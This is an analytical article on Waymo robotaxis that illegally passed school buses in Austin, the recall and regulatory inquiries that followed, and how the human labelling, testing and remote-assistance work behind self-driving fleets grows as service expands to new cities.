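The NTSB does not say how certain the software was. If it started at 50 per cent, a "No" from the more accurate assistants would lower that to 1 per cent. That may still be too high, because a wrong "No" can send the car towards a child crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting a little longer at a parked bus.

### Checks on remote answers and labels

The software's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the assistant thought the vehicle was another kind of bus, or recognized a school bus but missed the lights. Two separate questions would show which mistake the assistant had made. An option to answer "can't tell", with the car waiting until the view improves, would also remove the pressure to guess. NTSB has not described what the assistant could see, which answers were available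 or how long the assistant had to respond.

Waymo could also require a second assistant to agree before a car leaves a suspected school bus. Suppose the software sends assistants queries about roughly 50 active buses a week, and they wrongly answer "No" to one in 100. One assistant would then release a car by mistake about every two weeks. Two assistants whose mistakes were unrelated would both be wrong about once in four years. But if glare hides the lights in the image, both may make the same mistake, so the second assistant should see a later frame or the view from a different camera. The software could also check the scene again just before the car moves and keep the car stopped if it still detects a stop arm.

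A wrong answer can do further damage if it becomes a training label. The 12 January recording would then be labeled as needless caution, and retraining on it would make the model less likely to stop for the next bus. Waymo has not said whether it trains on assistants' answers. An annotator who reviewed the whole clip would have an advantage over the assistant, because later frames might show the stop arms folding in, which would prove they had been out.

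Managers can measure how often assistants and annotators make such mistakes by mixing clips with known answers into their work. They can also have another reviewer check every case in which the person and the software disagree. In the school district's own procedure, software flags a possible violation, staff at the camera company BusPatrol review the video, and a police officer decides whether to issue a ticket, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Two people must therefore agree before a $300 ticket is issued, whereas NTSB describes only one person's answer before the car moved.

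Even correct labels may penalize passing a school bus too lightly. Under the rubric for Waymo's public dataset, a trajectory whose only fault is breaking traffic law can still score 8 out of 10. A rule that the car must never pass an active school bus would suit this case better than a small deduction.

### Why the passes continued

Several explanations are possible for the passes after the November update, and the evidence for them is uneven.

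The data from the December session may have differed too much from what the cars meet on the street. In a car park, staff can switch a bus's signals on and off at known times, which gives exact labels for many makes of bus. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data on different lighting patterns and conditions. But two cars and seven parked buses cannot easily reproduce the traffic on East Oltorf Street, where other drivers were passing on both sides of the road. Staged data could improve the model's recognition of the lights without teaching it to wait while other drivers keep going. This could explain the January passes, but not the four or so that came before the session or soon after the update.

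Slow retraining could explain why the session had no immediate effect. Two of the later passes came within about a month of it, and Waymo may not have installed a model trained on the new data by then. The company can change its software much faster. It began installing the November fix six days after approving it and finished 12 days later. However, changing which of two behaviours takes priority is probably quicker than collecting and labelling new images of buses, training on them and testing the result for regressions.

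The signals may have been hard to interpret. On 12 January the software sent a question about them, so at least one of the two facts in the question was uncertain, even though the weather was good and flashing red lights and a stop arm are obvious to a person nearby. Distance, sunlight and passing vehicles could all make the lights harder to see on camera. A brief or late signal is unlikely to explain the 1 December pass, because the lights had been on for almost a minute.

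Human error is the best-documented explanation, but the evidence for it covers only one pass. NTSB is still investigating the other Austin cases and has not said whether remote assistants were involved. If they were, better training of the driving model would have done little to prevent those passes.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects that the underlying cause is a shift at Waymo towards end-to-end learning. She told The Verge that the incidents have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Koopman raises the same possibility and has long expected end-to-end models to improve ordinary driving while making unusual cases harder to fix. Waymo says it uses a mixture of end-to-end and older methods. The recall confirms that a change to the prediction method triggered one fault, but such a change can cause a regression in either kind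 of system, so the link to end-to-end learning remains speculation.

### When the passes stopped

Before the update, the district recorded about 1.5 passes a week. At that rate, it would have recorded nine in the roughly six weeks of term between 17 November and 14 January, but it recorded six. If the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in five. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. That may be true, but the Austin counts are too small to confirm it.

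The larger change seems to have come later. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), the same as the number of passes recorded up to 14 January, so there were few or no new passes in about seven weeks of term. If passes had continued at the earlier rate of one a week, the chance of seven weeks without any would be about 1 in 1,000. The Verge dates one pass to 19 January, which would move the change by only a few days. But reviewing video takes time, so the March total may not include a recent pass.

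In November 2026, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If this is correct, Waymo went about 20 more weeks of term in Austin without a citation, when the old rate of 1.5 a week would have led to about 30. Data from the car park, new instructions for remote assistants, routes that avoid buses or some combination of these could explain the improvement, but Waymo has not said which.

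On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

That finding shows that the problem outlasted the fix, but not that the fix had no effect. About 13 weeks of term passed between the start of the 2025 school year and 17 November, and about 35 more before NHTSA opened the query. If the weekly number of passes had stayed constant, 73 per cent would have come after the fix, so a bare majority could reflect a substantial fall. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026),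 so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

The agency must also be counting more than Austin's tickets, because only six of the 25 passes recorded there came after the fix, far from a majority. The other cases it counted may have happened in other cities, or come from reports that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district. The Verge suggests that Austin's cameras are part of the reason so many cases emerged there. Where buses have no cameras, Waymo's cars could pass them without being cited, so the company's claim is much stronger evidence about Austin than about the rest of its service.

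In a recall query, the agency asks for information about a fix. The query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo will answer the agency's questions and wants to discuss how recalls should work for software that changes continually. Waymo's vehicles evidently also moved off too early in situations that did not involve school buses. Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

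### The comparison with human drivers

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, conceded that Waymo's 24 tickets were a small share of the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But about 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune. He said the company must have known about the violations because it had paid each ticket on time.

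The 98 per cent figure is poor evidence that tickets teach people to stop. Koopman estimates that only about 1 per cent of human drivers in the area had been caught. A driver who learned nothing from a first ticket, and had an average chance of getting another, would therefore have about a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a second over the same period. The district's annual totals are better evidence. They fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 illegal passes to a little over 7,000 after the district installed the cameras.

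Waymo also drives far more than any individual. In October 2025 its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. That averages about 650 miles for each of the 3,067 recalled vehicles. Koopman puts the Austin fleet at 200 cars, which would drive 130,000 miles a week at that average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need almost 11 years to cover that distance, and a second ticket in that time would not be surprising.

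Distance driven explains only part of the difference. Koopman compares 24 tickets for 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per cent, with 1 per cent for human drivers. Those 200 cars drove about as far as 570 private cars, which would have received about six tickets at the human rate, a quarter of Waymo's total. This estimate is rough because private cars do some of their driving on motorways or outside the district, while robotaxis drive on city streets and may meet more school buses per mile. A fair comparison would count illegal passes per encounter with an active school bus, for both human drivers and Waymo.

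Pickford's complaint is fairer when applied to the software as a whole. A ticket corrects only one human driver, whereas a company can use one recorded failure to change every car in its fleet. Waymo can use the time and place on a ticket to find its own recording of the pass. By 5 November the district had recorded 14 passes, and it kept recording them for another ten weeks. The repeated passes in a small area supplied plenty of examples, but the fault was not tied to one junction, and different passes may have needed different fixes.

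### Keeping cars away from the buses

A company that has not yet fixed a fault can keep its cars out of the situations that trigger it. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle. It could have avoided known bus stops at pick-up times, or treated every stopped school bus as active regardless of its lights. Much of the necessary information already existed, since the district publishes its stops with estimated times and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

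The more precisely a company can target the restriction, the less service it loses. Cummings thought that 45 minutes off the road each morning and afternoon would be enough. The district's letter asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a total of over eight hours a day. Avoiding individual stops would disrupt service far less and would suit a geofenced service with known bus routes. But it would not cover a late bus or an unscheduled trip, so the car would still need to recognise the signals and wait.

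## How the human work grows as Waymo enters new cities

Waymo took months to stop its cars from passing school buses in Austin, even though school buses were a known hazard. Every new city adds hazards that nobody at Waymo has labelled, and the company also has to make sure each software update keeps the old fixes working everywhere else. The work per city may shrink, depending on how much of what Waymo learned in one city applies in the next.

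### The chance that the next situation is new

Suppose engineers sort every difficult situation that their fleet records into kinds, such as a cyclist hidden by a hedge or a lorry reversing out of a building site. After *N* situations, let *n*₁ be the number of kinds that have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next situation is of a kind never seen before at

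*n*₁ / *N*.

This is because a fleet that had seen all but one of the logged situations would find the remaining one new only if its kind appears once in the full log. That is true of *n*₁ of the *N* situations, so about the same share of future situations should be new.

In an invented log of 10,000 situations, the engineers find 400 kinds, 200 of which came up only once. The estimated chance that the next situation is a new kind is therefore 200 / 10,000, or 2 per cent. More driving lowers this figure, but it falls slowly when there are many rare kinds. In the example below, the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of situations.

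| Situations recorded | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1,265 | 632 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

When the fleet has a hundred times as much experience, each encounter is ten times less likely to be of a new kind. But by then the fleet has met ten times as many kinds, so if annotators have to judge each one, their total work has grown tenfold.

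The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations, since counting the hedge at dusk as a separate kind raises *n*₁. It also leaves out hazards that nobody noticed as the car drove past. It assumes that the next situation comes from the same streets as the log, which stops being true when the fleet enters another city.

### A second city and a fiftieth

Suppose the fleet with the 2 per cent estimate enters a second city, where 95 per cent of difficult situations are of a general sort and 5 per cent are peculiar to the place. At first, the chance that a situation is new is

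0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069,

or about 7 per cent. The local situations are one in 20 of the total but cause almost three-quarters of the surprises.

The same idea gives a rough model of the human work, in which all the numbers are illustrative. The first city presents 1,000 kinds of situation that need correction, 800 general and 200 local. Each later city adds another 200 local kinds. The general kinds follow the square-root pattern, so the fleet has encountered 800√*c* of them after *c* cities. For each new kind, annotators score three trajectories in each of 20 clips, for a total of 60 judgements.

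Those 20 clips then join a permanent test set. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose engineers rerun the whole set after each of ten updates per city launch. Software scores most of the results, and people check the 1 per cent it cannot score.

| City | New kinds | Judgements on new kinds | Clips to retest after each update | Human checks of retests | Total human work |
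|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 62,000 |
| 2nd | 531 | 31,900 | 30,600 | 3,100 | 35,000 |
| 7th | 357 | 21,400 | 70,300 | 7,000 | 28,400 |
| 14th | 309 | 18,500 | 115,900 | 11,600 | 30,100 |
| 50th | 257 | 15,400 | 313,100 | 31,300 | 46,700 |

The second city needs little more than half as much human work as the first. After that, the number of judgements on new kinds keeps falling but never drops below 12,000, because each city has 200 local kinds. The number of checks keeps rising because the test set never shrinks. The total of judgements and checks is lowest in the seventh city, and by the fiftieth it is about 64 per cent higher.

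The human work per city keeps falling for longer if people have to check a smaller share of retests. If better software cut that share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the work per city would be lowest at about the thirty-eighth city instead of the seventh. The work falls at first only because some judgements carry over from earlier cities. If none did, each city would need 60,000 judgements plus a growing number of checks, so the work per city would rise from the start.

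In the model, each correction works the first time. The school buses show that this is optimistic. The model also leaves out any benefit that correcting one kind of situation might have for others, which is probably too pessimistic.

### Hazards too rare to fix one by one

Koopman has long argued that the tail of rare events may be too heavy for this kind of correction to work. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and engineers test it for a billion miles. The last row below adds the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

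| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Almost all | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind seen | Hardly any surprises remain | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | About 0% | 99% |

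In the second case, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 successful fixes make the car about 1 per cent safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this approach "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail could keep the car from ever becoming acceptably safe.

Nobody has shown which case is closer to real roads, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The second case is also extreme, because all the surprises are equally rare and each fix helps with only one of them, but a model that has learned to stop for a sofa in the road will probably stop for a wardrobe too.

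A company could check its own logs to see how many of its cars' surprises are repeats. At one surprise per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars would have met about 270 by the end of June 2026. If nearly all of them were different, Waymo would be close to Koopman's second case, but if most were repeats, fixing them one by one should work well. Waymo's public safety data sort crashes into only 11 types, far too few to show which surprises are repeats.

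In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that ordinary objects can also make a hard case. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but the car may pass the fixed sign once it has stopped and the way is clear, while it must wait for the worker to turn the other sign round. Other hard cases come from local customs, such as putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces, or the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the lights change to green, so more cities mean more cases. Koopman thinks catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

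However, Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that many of the mishaps in robotaxi companies' new markets involved fairly common situations, including school buses, rather than rare ones. A count of new kinds of failure would not include them. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels unusual driving data, told the publication that many executives would be comfortable if the bar were 99.9 per cent, but that many traditional carmakers had learned it is closer to 99.997. The higher bar allows about one-thirtieth as many failures, so even a familiar situation may need many rounds of correction.

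### Waymo's growth and preparation

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. These five figures add up to the total, so it apparently leaves out the newer cities, although Carrier Management reported that Waymo was already operating in 11 metropolitan areas by May. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026).

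At the start of September, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. That brought its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* and cites Bloomberg's estimates of their size, some of which appear below.

| Area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
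|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | Over 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | Over 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |

Waymo starts with a small service area in each city and then expands it. In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The San Diego service had opened only eight weeks earlier. Waymo had opened its app to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa two weeks before the announcement, according to its *From the road* (2026).

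Well before Waymo carries its first passenger in a city, it maps the city on a large scale and has people drive or supervise the cars. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes plans to map a German city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026) reports that in July Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Public rides began in three of the four cities about eight weeks after that announcement.

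Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says the company's maps "jump-start" pre-launch checks, so that the service can be driverless from its first public trip. The car uses the map as one more input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for whatever has changed, such as a detour. The driving model carries over from city to city, and the map is the clearest example of work that each new city requires. Waymo says software keeps its maps up to date, but gives no figure for the labour involved.

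Waymo's expansion from 11 metropolitan areas in May to 13 or 14 in September suggests that it does not repeat the work of its first city each time. The expansion does not prove that the human work per city is falling, because a company that hires quickly can open cities faster with the same amount of work for each. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish the supervised miles and annotation hours for each city, in launch order.

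Waymo's crash data show how the cars perform after this preparation. They had 0.56 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Among the newer markets, Austin's rate was just below that range at 0.52, and Atlanta's was within it at 0.81. Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. The cities also differ in difficulty, and Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Still, these figures show no sign that the driving became less safe as Waymo moved beyond its first cities.

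### Driver, Simulator and Critic

In the growth model, the amount of human work depends heavily on the share of cases that people must check. To reduce that share, Waymo has software do most of the checking. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems. The Driver plans the car's trajectory, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data to train the Driver, and the Critic evaluates how well the Driver drove.

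All three come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers adapt it into a "teacher" for each job. The teachers are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so engineers train a smaller "student" to reproduce what each teacher does.

The systems work together in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts on the road:

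1. The Critic searches the logs of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them.
3. The Simulator tests the new Driver, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the update if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

In the correction loop for the left turn, people judged the clips and supplied the better trajectory. Here, the Critic does much of the judging. Waymo does not explain how it generates the alternatives or how often people review them, but says the Critic frees its engineers to work on the most complex cases.

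At an average of 12.5 miles an hour, 4 million miles a week is 320,000 hours of driving. Watching all of it would take 8,000 people working 40 hours a week. If the Critic flagged one hour in every thousand, eight people could watch the flagged hours.

But those eight people would see only what the Critic had flagged. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 serious mistakes a week and the Critic flags 950 of them. If another eight people watched randomly chosen unflagged driving full time, they would find a missed mistake about once every 20 weeks. They would do better to watch driving where they had reason to expect trouble, such as trips on streets the fleet has just started to serve or trips that drew complaints.

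The Critic may also miss some of what the Driver misses, because both come from the same foundation model. Waymo says that without a robust Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate system in the car checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo does not report in either of its two accounts how often the Critic agrees with human judges, which Song and colleagues measured for DriveCritic.

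### Many tests from one judgement

Simulated variants of a scene can extend each human judgement to more situations. Waymo has built a simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Engineers can send the car along a different route from the one it drove, change the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or type in a new time of day or kind of weather. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge range of videos, it can produce events that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

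An annotator might decide once that the car should creep forward at the junction with the hedge. Engineers could then simulate the scene in rain, at dusk and with a faster cyclist, and software could detect any collision without another human judgement. But the right action can change between variants. If the cyclist is 100 metres further away, creeping forward may be needlessly hesitant, and the original label would then be wrong.

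Koopman's 2018 slides list another limitation of simulation, that it "only tests things you have thought of". A generator with broad knowledge of the world relaxes this limit, but people still have to request unusual scenes, such as one with an elephant, and they won't request a local custom they have never heard of. Waymo describes many striking scenes but reports no measurement of how much they improve the driving. The best evidence that generated hazards help comes from *World Engine*, which tested a different system.

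### What Waymo has measured

Waymo's research papers contain firmer evidence on a related question, whether more data and computing make a driving model better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 *MotionLM*-type models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The data covered 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, less than the fleet now covers in two weeks.

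The models' prediction error fell smoothly as the team used more computing power for training. To best use ten times as much computing power, a model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers suggest one reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

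The team then adapted the models to plan the car's driving along a given route and ran them in closed loop for 30 seconds per scene. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and some reacted. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as training compute increased.

This supports the idea that scale improves actual driving as well as open-loop scores. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a precise law for the closed-loop results. The curves also flattened towards a limit, perhaps because the dataset was too small or the models received too little detail about each scene.

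The paper does not test models in cities absent from their training data, so it cannot show that scale reduces the human work needed in the next city. It also used only data from human driving, whereas the outer loop depends on learning from the Driver's own trips.

In one of its experiments, researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of other road users' movements were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. A car passes many other vehicles on each trip, so this could reduce the number of miles that specialist drivers need to cover in a new city. But the experiment measured prediction error, not how well the models drove, and all the data came from Waymo's own vehicles.

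### A few supervisors for many cars

Remote assistance work grows with the number of cars and how often they need help, and a company cannot finish it before a launch. Unlike annotation, it also cannot be postponed, because a car stuck at a junction needs help right away.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, made an early study of how to divide a few supervisors among many robots while also using their help as training data. They measured the return on human effort as

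(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where *M* is the number of supervisors, *N* is the number of robots and the reward counts completed tasks. A fleet scores well if it completes many tasks with little help.

Fleet-DAgger ranks robots by priority and sends each free supervisor to the highest-ranked one. Its best version ranks stuck robots first, then those whose model is uncertain about the next action, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are so that supervisors can give demonstrations that improve the shared model.

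In simulations with 100 robots and ten trained programs acting as human supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. The tasks were walking on two or four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The advantage was small with four real robot arms and two people, partly because people choose freely between equally good actions, so a model trained on their choices can look uncertain when it needs no help.

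Some of this does not suit taxis. A robot arm can sit idle while supervisors teach other robots, but a stalled car blocks traffic. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that supervisors understand each scene perfectly and switch between robots instantly, whereas Koopman thinks an assistant may need tens of seconds or more to understand a complicated scene.

Neither of Waymo's accounts of its AI gives the number of remote assistants per car, so every figure below except the fleet size is invented. Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars. If each car asked for help once every two hours and each answer took a minute, 30 assistants would be busy on average. A staff of 50, one for every 72 cars, would leave a comfortable margin.

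That margin exists only if cars need help at different times. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a power cut in San Francisco one December stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars at once. If 500 cars needed help at the same time, the 50 assistants would take ten minutes to help them all, even if each answer took only a minute and no other car needed help. Spreading the fleet over more cities helps because a power cut seldom affects two of them. This is one kind of human work whose cost per car could fall as Waymo expands.

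Empty trips also increase the human work per paid mile. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half its miles had no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The empty miles add to the fleet's experience, but dividing the human work among only the paid miles almost doubles the amount per mile.

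### The case for general skill

Wayve, Tesla and the Canadian company Waabi are betting that a model trained on varied enough driving will need little work in each new city. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* describes their systems as end-to-end networks that the companies say can reason like a person.

The growth model shows why variety might matter more than volume. Suppose that half of all cities have trams. If a driving model trains in one city, there is an even chance that its data includes no trams. If it trains in ten cities chosen at random, that chance falls to about one in 1,000, even if the total amount of data stays the same. Many of the 200 kinds of hazard that the growth model treats as local would then turn out to occur in other cities too. A custom that exists in just one place, like the Pittsburgh Left, would still be new to the driving model. The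 case for general skill therefore depends on how many hazards are unique to one city rather than merely uncommon.

The published evidence is favourable but indirect. It includes Jaiswal's comparison of varied and larger datasets, and the transfer of Rowe and colleagues' model from Japan to Waymo's scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which an end-to-end model improved steadily as its data grew to 30,000 hours, and improved a great deal when rare situations made up a larger share of that data. None of these results measures the cost of opening a driverless service in another city. Wayve's 500-city tour could come closer to measuring it if the company published takeovers per mile on its first drives in each city and the amount of local data already used to train the model.

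Waymo rejects purely end-to-end driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison behind that statement, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead. The two approaches still overlap, because Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, but it adds maps, lidar, radar and a separate check on each planned trajectory.

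Even if a model drove very well in general, a company would still have to prove that it did so in each city. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has a certain kind of serious failure less than once in a million miles, the company needs about 3 million miles without one. Waymo's cars averaged 650 miles a week each in late 2025, and at that rate a new city's first 50 cars would take 92 weeks to drive that far. No company waits that long, so each launch relies partly on evidence from other cities, which is less reliable the more their streets differ from the new city's.
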